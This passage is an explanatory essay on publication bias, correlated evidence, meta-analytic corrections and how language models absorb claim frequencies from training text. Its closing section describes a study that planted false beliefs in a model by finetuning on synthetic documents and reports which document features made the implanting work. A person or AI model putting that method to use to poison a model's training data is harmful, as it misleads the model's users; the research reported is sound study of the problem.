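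Requiring more positive papers before accepting a claim does not help in this model when null results are scarce, because each new paper on a false claim then strengthens belief in it on average. With a power of 80%, a false positive rate of 5% and s = 0.05, about half the published studies of a false claim will be positive. But the community multiplies the odds by 16 for each positive result and divides them by only about 5 for each null one. After ten of each, it would put the odds at roughly 190,000 to 1 in favour of the false claim. A reader who applied the adjusted ratios to the same papers would put them at about 13 trillion to 1 against.

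A higher threshold makes the community read more papers, which helps only if papers are informative on average. Nissen and colleagues explain this with the mathematics of random walks. Which threshold belief reaches first depends largely on luck when the thresholds are close to the starting point, and on the average direction of the steps when they are far away. At a power of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, higher thresholds did not help when s was below about 0.1. With a false positive rate of 25%, they made the community more likely to accept false claims when s was below about 0.3.

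Nissen and colleagues do not recommend lax standards instead. With a threshold of 90% and an initial belief of 50%, a single positive paper would establish a claim. Lax standards do better in some of these cases only because a couple of early null results can end the research before more misleading papers appear.

Flexible analysis makes this worse because readers still assume a 5% false positive rate when the real one is higher. At 80% power, the average paper on a false claim makes readers more confident in it once s falls below about 0.09. If the real false positive rate is 25%, that threshold rises to about 0.59. In these simulations, some false claims still became accepted even when every null result was published.

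The bias against null results may already weaken as a claim gains acceptance, because a null result is more surprising, and so easier to publish, when everyone believes the claim. Early papers on fluctuating asymmetry, the idea that symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates, all reported strong effects, and null results became more common once the idea was established. When Nissen and colleagues made null results easier to publish as belief rose in their model, the community accepted far fewer false claims in many of their scenarios.

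Real fields have safeguards that the model leaves out. Researchers may lose interest in a false claim before it is accepted, or notice that it conflicts with what they already know. If an effect could go in either direction, false positives would point both ways and a review could reveal the inconsistency. The supplement has less of this protection, since a manufacturer is unlikely to publicize a trial in which people slept worse.

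### Studies that share their mistakes

Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that the studies are independent given whether the claim is true. Two trials of a supplement that works can tend to agree because it works without violating this assumption, but the assumption fails if they also tend to be wrong together.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. This smaller number is the effective number of sources. If n sources are equally precise and their errors have an average correlation of r, it is:

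n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, but averaging correlated ones divides it only by the amount above, because the shared part of the error does not cancel out. Twenty sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 independent sources. The second source adds a third of an independent source, and the twentieth adds about 0.005. However many sources there are, the total never exceeds 1/r, which is two at a correlation of 0.5 and ten at a correlation of 0.1. In the latter case, as Kamitani and Shirakawa note, it hardly matters whether there are 100 studies or 1,000.

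They also show that, when errors follow a bell curve, the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows in proportion to the effective number. As a rough guide, twenty positive papers, each with a likelihood ratio of 16, have a combined ratio of 16^1.9, or about 200, if r is 0.5. Treating them as independent would give a number with 25 digits. If heavy publication bias has also reduced each paper's ratio to 2.8, the combined ratio is only about 7.

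The formula applies when every source gets equal weight, but a reader who knows where the dependence comes from can do better. Of the twelve supplement papers, ten rest on one trial and the other two report a trial each. If papers on the same trial share all their errors and papers on different trials share none, the average correlation across all pairs of papers is 0.68, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.4. If the three independent trials were equally precise, a reader who counted each one once would have three trials' worth of information. The equal-weight average loses about half of that because it counts one trial ten times.

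Language models have correlated errors too, so asking several of them whether the supplement works would provide fewer independent opinions than the number of models asked. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models and found an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. With independent judges that had the same error rates, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

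In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged pairs of answers provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Choosing models from different families or changing the prompts did not remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. Variety therefore helps somewhat, but even a varied panel provides much less evidence than its size suggests.

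### Whether the number of agreeing experts matters

Philosophers have argued about the same problem with people. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers whether a layperson who hears two experts disagree should side with the one more experts support. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers make the guru's opinion no more credible, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

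Goldman derives this from Bayes' rule. Suppose the layperson already knows that expert X believes a claim and then learns that expert Y believes it too. Y's agreement multiplies the odds by:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

A blind follower is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. It is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

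This does not require complete independence. Y might run a separate experiment, or might hear X's reasons, look for objections and find that none succeeds. Goldman thinks laypeople can often expect scientists to criticise one another in this way, and that near-unanimous agreement may then deserve weight. He objects to letting a modest majority settle the question, since the minority may be more reliable or more independent. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise siding with the creationists.

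The philosopher David Coady replies that deference can itself be evidence. He argues that experts are usually good at recognising who else is reliable. If most climate scientists accept the conclusions of a few colleagues, their acceptance is evidence for those conclusions even if they have not checked the work themselves, because they could have trusted someone else. Alexandra (2014) describes this argument in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now* and finds it persuasive.

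This reply fits Goldman's formula better than it seems to. Scientists who would not trust a careless colleague are more likely to agree with a colleague who is right, so their agreement is evidence that the colleague is right. How well and how independently people choose whom to trust is still disputed. If a hundred scientists trust the same colleague because of that colleague's prestigious job, their judgments are strongly correlated and may be worth little more as evidence than one judgment.

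Similarly, a review that cites a supplement trial could add evidence if its author examined the trial and would have left out a poor one. But a reviewer who cites trials because they are positive adds little, and the citation counts for antidepressant trials suggest this may be common. Alexandra makes a related objection to Coady's claim that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Workplace rumours do tend to become more accurate, because employees care whether they are true and know which colleagues to believe. But in a group that already shares a false belief, a rumour can spread because it fits that belief.

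John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that people may presume experts are independent when they have no evidence against it, and then count them. This is reasonable for strangers who report the same car accident, but harder to defend for published studies, which are well known to pass through the same filters.

Sources can also be dependent without any contact between them. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, each correct 90% of the time. One person uses the first method and says a bird is female, while millions use the second and say it is male. If nobody ever misapplies a method, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. The millions count as one opinion, even if each discovered the method alone, because anyone who knew one of their answers could predict the rest. The two 1993 vitamin E studies had a milder form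 of this problem, because they shared a weakness although neither copied the other.

Barnett proposes asking how predictable the agreement was in advance. Suppose Beth and Chad each answer five out of six logic questions correctly. Beth's answer alone has an 83% chance of being right. If Chad always copies her, his agreement leaves that chance unchanged. If they work independently, his agreement raises it to 96%. If he copies her answer but has a 50% chance of catching and correcting any mistake, his agreement raises it to 91%.

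Agreement between sources that rarely make the same mistakes can be worth more than agreement between independent sources. If Beth and Chad have different strengths and almost never get the same question wrong, an answer they agree on is nearly certain to be right. Something similar may hold for people with opposing interests. If a company that sells a competing sleep remedy paid for a trial and published the finding that the supplement works, that paper could deserve more weight than several from the supplement's manufacturer.

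## How statistics can correct for missing results

Counting papers as positive or null ignores the size of the effects they report, which selective publication also distorts. Suppose the supplement improves sleep by 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it in trials with a standard error of 0.1. The standard error measures how far a trial's estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. A benefit is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 0.196 here. If only trials that find a significant benefit are published, their estimates average about 0.28.

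Selective publication inflates smaller true effects more. A true effect of 0.1 appears on average as about 0.25, and a supplement with no effect appears to have an effect of 0.23. More trials of the same size don't help, because they are selected for publication in the same way.

Larger trials give more accurate published estimates. If the true effect is 0.2, the average published estimate is 0.20 for trials with a standard error of 0.05 and 0.50 for those with a standard error of 0.2. Several correction methods rely on this tendency for small studies to report larger effects than big ones.

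### The fail-safe number

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed an early check in 1979. It starts from each study's z-score, which is its estimate divided by its standard error, and asks how many unpublished studies with an average z-score of zero would make the combined result nonsignificant. For k published studies, the answer is:

(sum of the z-scores)² / 2.71 − k

Rosenthal's fail-safe number is the number of unpublished studies with null results that would make a combined finding non-significant. He suggested that a finding from k studies was safe if this number exceeded 5k + 10, which is 60 for ten studies. But if trials were published only when they found a significant benefit, ten published trials of a useless supplement would have an average z-score of about 2.34. Their fail-safe number would be about 190, well above the threshold.

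The number does not estimate how many studies are missing, and it is calculated from the published z-scores without correcting them for selective reporting. If each team tried seven independent outcomes and reported any significant benefit, about 16% of trials of a useless supplement would appear to succeed by chance. Ten published successes would then require only about 50 unpublished failures.

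### Funnel plots and trim-and-fill

A funnel plot shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. Without publication bias, large studies cluster at the top and small ones spread out evenly below them. If unfavourable small studies are missing, one bottom corner is emptier than the other.

Trim-and-fill is meant to restore the symmetry. According to *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses of the value per statistical life*, the procedure removes the most extreme estimates on the crowded side until the plot is symmetrical, and recalculates the average from the rest. It then puts the removed studies back and adds a mirror image of each on the other side. *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine* calls it the most popular correction in meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies.

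The procedure can't fully correct for a strict filter. If only significant benefits are published and the smallest standard error is 0.05, every published estimate is above 0.098. The recalculated average is an average of some of those estimates, so it must also be above 0.098, even if the true effect is zero. *Correcting bias in meta-analyses* reports simulations in which both trim-and-fill and an uncorrected average had false positive rates approaching 100% under publication bias.

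A funnel plot can also be lopsided for reasons other than missing results. Small trials might enrol sicker patients or supervise the treatment more closely, and so produce larger effects. In simulations from *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020), trim-and-fill became more biased as the true effects varied more between studies.

### Regression on the standard error

Another approach, the precision-effect test (PET), fits a line that predicts a study's effect from its standard error, giving precise studies more weight. The line's value at a standard error of zero estimates the effect that an infinitely large study would find. A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error instead.

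Suppose equal numbers of published trials have standard errors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and only trials that find a significant benefit are published. The table compares what each method would give on average, ignoring chance variation.

| True effect | Uncorrected weighted average | PET | PEESE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

PET is accurate when the supplement does nothing, but it corrects too much when the supplement works. PEESE is more accurate for a supplement that works, but it shows a benefit even when there is none. Researchers therefore often combine the two as PET-PEESE, which uses the PEESE estimate if PET indicates an effect and the PET estimate otherwise.

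The errors arise because selection doesn't produce a straight line. *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy, shows that such regressions can test for publication bias but generally give a biased estimate of the average effect when it exists. The regressions also require studies of different sizes, and they give misleading results if small studies measure systematically different effects from large ones.

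### P-curve

P-curve avoids the problem of missing null results by using only the exact p-values of the significant findings. If the supplement does nothing, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so about 20% fall below 0.01. With a true effect of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.1, about 55% do. The method finds the effect size whose predicted distribution best matches the observed p-values.

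The p-curve correction works only if the studies measure much the same effect. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) describes p-curve as a selection model that assumes a single true effect. If effects vary, studies of larger effects reach significance more often, so the estimate is biased towards those larger effects.

Flexible analysis can also change the distribution of p-values, but *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that selective reporting can be undetectable when true effects vary enough. It warns against taking a smooth distribution of test results as evidence of honesty.

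### Selection models

A selection model describes the filter explicitly. Let f*(x | θ) be the probability density of a study's estimate x if the true effect is θ, and let p(x) be the probability that such an estimate gets published. The density of a published estimate is then:

f(x | θ) = p(x) × f*(x | θ) / E[p(X*) | θ]

The denominator is the chance that a study of an effect of size θ gets published. It corrects the likelihood just as the shares of published studies corrected the likelihood ratio of a positive paper. Suppose significant results are ten times as likely to be published as others, and a published trial reports an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. A true effect of 0.2 would make that estimate fairly probable, but so would a smaller one. Studies of smaller effects are less likely to be published, so the correction favors smaller effects, and the true effect with the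 highest likelihood is about 0.11.

Fitting the model to many studies means multiplying their likelihoods and finding the parameter values that make the whole set of results most probable. A common version has three unknowns: the average true effect, how much true effects vary, and how likely a nonsignificant result is to be published relative to a significant one.

Andrews and Kasy show two ways to estimate the publication probabilities from data. The first uses replications, in which researchers repeat published experiments and report the outcome whatever it is. If the original and the replication are equally precise and every original result was published, pairs where only the original is significant should be as common as pairs where only the replication is. If there are 50 pairs of the first kind and 5 of the second, significant results were ten times as likely to be published as nonsignificant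 ones.

The second method needs only the original studies. If true effects don't depend on study size, the results of small studies should look like those of large studies with extra random noise. Where they don't, the gaps suggest which results were less likely to be published. Both methods estimate only how likely some results are to be published relative to others.

In 18 economics experiments that other researchers had replicated, the first method implied that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones, and the second method gave a figure of about 26 times. Both are much larger than the threefold gap in the survey experiments that Franco and colleagues traced. But the replicators had chosen each paper's most important significant finding, so the estimates partly reflect which results researchers presented as their main findings. After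 correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with 2 before.

Publication selection was weaker in research on whether minimum wages reduce employment. Nonsignificant results were about 30% as likely to be published as significant negative effects, and correcting for this roughly halved the average estimated effect. In a small set of deworming trials, the estimates were too uncertain to show whether selection occurred.

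### When the corrections disagree

These methods can give very different answers from the same data. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* applied them to experiments on whether subtle cues change people's behaviour. The last column below gives each method's highest false positive rate across simulated conditions that the researchers considered plausible.

| Method | Estimated effect | Worst-case false positive rate |
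|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.64 | 63% |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.40 | 39% |
| PET | −0.71 | 16% |
| PEESE | 0.03 | 29% |
| P-curve | 0.64 | 88% |
| Three-parameter selection model | 0.30 | 14% |

Only PET and the selection model stayed below the researchers' 20% limit, but their estimates differ by a standard deviation. One suggests that the cues backfire, and the other is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

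Selection models can also mislead when effects vary. In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) simulated a literature in which the true effects averaged zero but had a skewed distribution, and half of the nonsignificant results were missing. The uncorrected average was 0.13. A standard selection model fitted the skew as selection in favour of nonsignificant results, which raised the estimate to 0.17.

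Schimmack also tested how often such methods detect publication bias. With 100 studies, the selection model detected it 77% of the time if its assumptions held and none of the significant findings were false. If 40% of the significant findings were false and the filter was gradual rather than a sharp cutoff, it detected the bias only 10% of the time, even with 1,000 studies. Z-curve, which Schimmack helped develop, detected it 27% of the time. A test that finds no publication bias is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

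The literature on these methods has its own incentive problem, because researchers who propose a new correction usually test it on simulated data they designed themselves. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) built a shared set of simulations to reduce this problem. For almost every method, a significant average effect was nearly as likely when there was no real effect as when there was one, so its likelihood ratio was not far above 1. The exception was RoBMA, which averages the results of several corrections and was developed with Bartoš's help. Nonsignificant averages were more informative, so an effect's disappearance after correction is stronger evidence against it than its survival would be for it.

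Correcting for publication bias can still be much better than ignoring it. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) reports simulations in which the most accurate forecasts, under every level of publication bias, came from a method that corrected for the bias and accounted for differences between studies. Under strong bias, the uncorrected methods' 95% intervals contained the replication result less than 85% of the time. But correction can make the answer worse when there is no publication bias. *Correcting bias in meta-analyses* reports that an ordinary average outperformed all the corrections in that case, and suggests relying on an ordinary average only for sets of registered reports.

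It makes sense to run several corrections and see whether the conclusion still holds, but not to average their estimates without asking which assumptions fit. Some researchers already choose corrections by their assumptions. *Sorting the mind*, a plan for a review of nerve stimulation and cognition, dropped trim-and-fill and p-curve because they handle varying effects poorly. It kept PET-PEESE and selection models for use if there are at least ten studies. Many reviews have fewer. According to *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine*, the median meta-analysis in the Cochrane database has only three effect sizes.

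### How often significant findings would replicate

The same statistical framework can estimate how much to trust a single published finding. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) calculated the chance that repeating a study with the same number of participants would again produce a significant result in the same direction. They first used a selection model to estimate the spread of true effects in a field, corrected for publication bias. Then, for a given p-value, they worked out which true effects could have produced it and averaged the chance of a successful replication over those effects.

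They checked the method against 70 real replications in economics, psychology and social science, adjusting for the larger samples that most replicators had used. The predicted probabilities closely matched the actual success rates. The Brier score was 0.216, slightly better than the 0.220 for prediction markets in which researchers had bet on the same replications. In psychology the score was 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The method did worse than the markets in social science and better in economics.

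| Field | Chance of replication at p = 0.05 | Chance at p = 0.01 | Share of findings at p = 0.05 with less than a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Psychology | 22% | 37% | 30% |
| Experimental social science | 10% | 23% | 77% |

The last column is the least certain. It depends on an assumed shape for the distribution of true effects, and the estimates for economics and social science rest on only 18 and 21 original studies. The check against real replications covered the average predictions but not these shares. Vu and Faridani analysed 21,740 test results from economics journals using a method that assumes no particular shape for the distribution. For results at p = 0.05, the chance of replication was 34% for randomized trials and 43% to 50% for observational studies, which tended to have much larger samples.

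Vu and Faridani attribute the low figures to small studies rather than to publication bias. In their model, journals decide whether to publish a study based only on its result, so they treat all studies with a p-value of 0.05 alike. Publication bias then affects how many of these findings are published, but not how likely each one is to replicate.

A failed replication doesn't show that the original finding was false. Vu and Faridani count an effect as "near zero" if a study of the original size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it. In economics, the effect behind a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near zero. One successful replication of the same size lowers this chance to 2%, but one failure raises it only to 21%, because small studies often miss real effects. In social science, the chance is 76% before any replication, and one success lowers it to 21%.

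### Why prose is not enough

The fail-safe number and p-curve need exact test results. Trim-and-fill, regression and selection models need an effect size and a standard error, on a common scale, from each independent study rather than each article. A reader also needs a registry to find out how many studies are missing in total, because the published results show only relative publication rates.

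The sentence "the supplement significantly improved sleep" gives the direction of the effect and implies that the p-value was below 0.05. In experimental economics, a finding described this way could have a 25% chance of replication or a more than 80% chance, which requires a p-value below 0.00006. A thousand such sentences would not narrow the range, because none of them gives the exact p-value. A language model could learn from them that the claim is common but would still lack the numbers a selection model needs.

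A model that retrieves the original papers can sometimes calculate the standard errors it needs to correct for missing results. For instance, if a trial reports an effect on sleep of 0.25 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45, the model can divide the interval's width by 3.92 to get a standard error of about 0.1. It can't do this with a news story that mentions only that sleep improved.

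## How frequency in training text becomes a model's answer

To predict text well, a model has to follow what people usually write, so it can answer that the supplement improves sleep merely because that claim is common.

### What next-word training fits

At each step of pretraining, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training lowers the average loss.

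Suppose many passages about the supplement reach a point where the next word is either "works" or "fails", and 70% of them continue with "works". If the model gives "works" a probability of p, its average loss is:

−0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.61 at p = 0.7, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.93 at p = 0.95. The same reasoning holds for any frequencies and any number of possible words.

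This formula does not depend on whether the supplement works. If the evidence as a whole gave it only a 20% chance of working, a model that predicted "works" with 20% probability would have a loss of 1.19, and further training would move that probability towards 70%.

The frequencies that matter are conditional on the preceding text. Suppose three in five of the passages come from shops, where 90% say the supplement works, and the rest come from medical reviews, where 40% do. The overall figure is still 70%, but an ideal predictor would assign "works" a probability of 90% after the opening of a shop page and 40% after that of a review. A user's question is also preceding text, so its wording can affect which frequencies the answer reflects.

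If a system samples words in proportion to the model's probabilities, 70% of its answers will be that the supplement works. If it always picks the most likely word, all of its answers will be that the supplement works, and the same would be true if the probability were 51%. Many systems fall in between because they raise the probabilities to a power greater than 1 before sampling. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% turns 70% into 84%.

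Picking the most likely answer can also correct for errors in the training text. If 40% of passages give the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly among twelve wrong ones, each wrong answer has only 5%, so the right one is always picked. Whether this step removes errors or amplifies them depends on whether the wrong passages give the same answer.

### Calibration to text and calibration to the world

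A model that fits the frequencies of claims in its training text is calibrated to the world only if those frequencies match how often the claims are true.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could lower its loss by giving its favourite answer less probability whenever it is 70% confident. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining makes any adjustment this simple that would help.

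To test this, they sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were models that reasoned step by step before answering.

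Nakkiran and colleagues stress that calibration always refers to a particular set of questions and answers. On trivia, most writers give the right answer, so a model calibrated to text is also close to being calibrated to the world. On the older antidepressant trials, a model could be calibrated to text and still be badly calibrated to the world. Suppose it learned about all 74 trials only from the journals, where 94% of the published trials appeared to succeed, and gave each trial a 94% probability of success. Its Brier score would be an excellent 0.06 against what the published articles reported, but 0.43 against the FDA's judgments. That is far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, and training on more of the same journals would not improve it.

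### Early evidence that models follow frequency

Researchers found the influence of frequency in models' errors. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, asked models to complete statements such as "The capital of Canada is" and counted how often each pair of words appeared in the same document of the training data. The models did worse on facts whose two parts seldom appeared together. In 38% of the errors made by GPT-J, the largest model whose training data they could search, the model had preferred a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For the rarest facts, the figure was 95%. For example, GPT-J answered that Google owned Bell Labs. The right answer was Nokia, but Google appeared with Bell Labs in about three times as many documents.

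Larger models and finetuning both raised accuracy without removing this pattern. But Kang and Choi counted words that appeared together, which is cruder than counting claims, because few documents that mention both Google and Bell Labs can have said that one owned the other.

Frequency in text can also differ greatly from frequency in the world. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, tested whether models understood abbreviations that doctors use. "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes, but with that meaning in only about a dozen documents of Dolma, a public training collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. Of the models they tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could interpret the abbreviation. Across 100 abbreviations, the counts in hospital notes and in Dolma had a rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 would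 mean the same order and 0 no relation.

More recently, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) measured frequency across models' entire training text in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They used two OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data, and counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens. They then gave the models pairs of these and asked which was more popular. The rankings from these answers had an average correlation with the number of mentions of 0.80 for the larger model and 0.74 for the smaller one.

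These figures probably overstate the link, because the sample contained only the most and least mentioned names of each type, and even a rough estimate of fame would separate them. The larger model's correlation was 0.51 among the most mentioned names alone and 0.31 among the least mentioned.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow training text more closely than they follow real popularity, which the researchers measured by Wikipedia page views. Their results don't establish this, because they compared the judgments and the page views only with the number of mentions, never with each other. The results for rarely mentioned names give the conclusion some support. Page views for those names had almost no relation to mentions, so popularity is unlikely to explain why the models' rankings still followed mentions slightly.

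*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found in 22 models that names with more page views tended to get higher probability. This can reduce accuracy, because the right option in the paper's question sets was often less popular than the wrong ones. Both of these 2026 papers concern names. Testing whether models treat the frequency of whole claims in the same way requires control over the claims in the training text.

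### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov achieved that control by training small models from scratch on mathematics. Each of the 5,000 problems in the main collection appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would not favour either.

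Krestnikov used two main kinds of error. Random errors changed one step unpredictably, so that 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11. Coherent errors applied one false rule to every problem of a type, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The measure of preference was the correct solution's share of probability against every error that the program writing the problems could have produced:

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

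A model that matched the frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of exactly 50%, however many errors are possible. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on these problems, although the measure understates their preference because they assign some probability to solutions that never occurred. On a second collection, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

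Earlier tests had suggested a much stronger preference because they compared the correct solution with only one wrong one. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and, unable to tell which error goes with a problem, divides the rest among twelve possible errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution is far more likely than any one of them, even though the model has only matched the frequencies in its training text. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution beat the error from the training text in 87.4% of comparisons and received 77.6% of their combined probability.

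Krestnikov made the same mistake in the first version of his paper. In one experiment, the correct solution won 47% of comparisons when the training text contained one false rule, and 79% when each problem's error came from one of two rules picked at random. Krestnikov took the increase as evidence that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress. But measured against all possible errors, the correct solution's share was 48% in both cases, and Krestnikov has withdrawn the argument.

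Against the main coherent rules, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. At 86 million parameters the correct solution's share was 48.8%, and part of the small shortfall arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Larger models gave similar results on problems they had not seen before:

| Errors in the training text | Correct share, 418 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
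|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Wrong amount predictable from one digit of the problem | 44.7% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 99.0% |

When the model could learn which wrong amount went with which digit, it favoured the correct solution less. This may reflect lower confidence in the right answer rather than a shift towards the wrong one, because the correct solution still had about 65% against the error that the training text would have contained. One exception among the consistent rules was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. It left the correct solution with 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

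Changing the proportions affected the two kinds of error very differently. When a coherent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the smallest model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72% of problems. When the rule supplied 80%, that figure rose to 90%. But with four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the text.

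Models also did not favor the truth over consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by one fixed set of substitutions. In the altered half, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models preferred the true version slightly less than half the time.

### Which kind of error publication bias resembles

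Nobody has run these experiments with a biased scientific literature, so any comparison is an inference. But publication bias seems much closer to a consistent false rule than to random error. For example, when journals misreported the older antidepressant trials, every change favoured the drug, so the errors could not cancel out.

The advantage that correct solutions have over random errors also depends on the question having many possible wrong answers, as a multiplication does. The question of whether the supplement improves sleep has only one, so if the right answer is no, every mistaken article adds to the same wrong answer.

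The truth may also be harder to infer in medicine than in mathematics. A model can learn the rules for solving a mathematical problem from thousands of other problems. It cannot use a general rule to work out whether a particular supplement works, so it has less information with which to correct a popular mistake.

Models may still resist false claims to some extent. Published estimates of a benefit vary even when they all err upwards, so a question about its size has many possible wrong answers. Text about sleep, chemistry or earlier failed remedies may also conflict with a false claim. When Krestnikov added checks from other kinds of problem to the tasks with a coherent false rule, models preferred the correct answer in 60% to 71% of comparisons. This evidence is limited because it comes only from pairwise comparisons, and the preference was weakest in the largest model.

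### Disputed medical claims in public training data

Jia and colleagues looked for a link between false claims in real training text and in models' answers. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims and searched three public training collections for documents that mentioned both halves of a claim, such as "vaccines" and "autism", within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o classified up to 100 of those documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither. The support ratio is the number of supporting documents divided by the total number that supported or opposed the claim.

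| Claim | Support ratio in Dolma | Estimated supporting documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets treat arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoridated water raises cancer risk | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

The autism claim had the most supporting documents of the twelve, but even more documents contradicted it. The magnet claim appeared far less often, but more documents supported it than contradicted it. Next-word training should respond more to this balance than to the totals, because the loss depends on the proportion of passages that continue each way.

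The models' answers fit this expectation loosely. The claims about magnets and fluoride had the highest support ratios across the collections, and none of the three models trained on these collections denied either claim. Across the 12 claims, how far the answers supported a claim had a correlation of 0.28 with its support ratio and −0.20 with its number of supporting documents. Jia and colleagues suggest that the ratio is the better guide but acknowledge that neither correlation is strong. With so few claims, a correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at most.

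The wording of the question had a clearer effect. When the researchers asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 85% of the answers denied the claim and 10% supported it. When the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", only 54% denied it and 31% supported it. We would expect this if answers follow conditional frequencies, since a text that opens by asking how a treatment works usually goes on to explain how. Instruction tuning could also have produced this effect by training the models to accept a user's premise.

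These models were small by current standards, with at most 11 billion parameters. The study shows that false claims are common in training text and that models sometimes repeat them. But the supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, with very few from peer-reviewed research, so the study provides little evidence about claims that are common because of what journals publish.

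### False claims that researchers plant

Adding a false claim to the training text and watching what changes tests cause and effect more directly. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) did this with 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a separate model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news stories, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

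Finetuned models treated most of the claims as true. They used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them when another model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were less robust.

To find out what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that were vague, inconsistent with the planted story and full of placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent and stating the claim directly in them both helped substantially, but making them more realistic mattered much less. If the same is true in pretraining, an abstract with a plainly stated benefit could influence a model more than a careful report with a hedged null result. Spin in an abstract could then affect what a model learns even when the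 full article contains the correct numbers.

The apparent credibility of the source had little effect. Models adopted the claims to about the same degree whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced adoption on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

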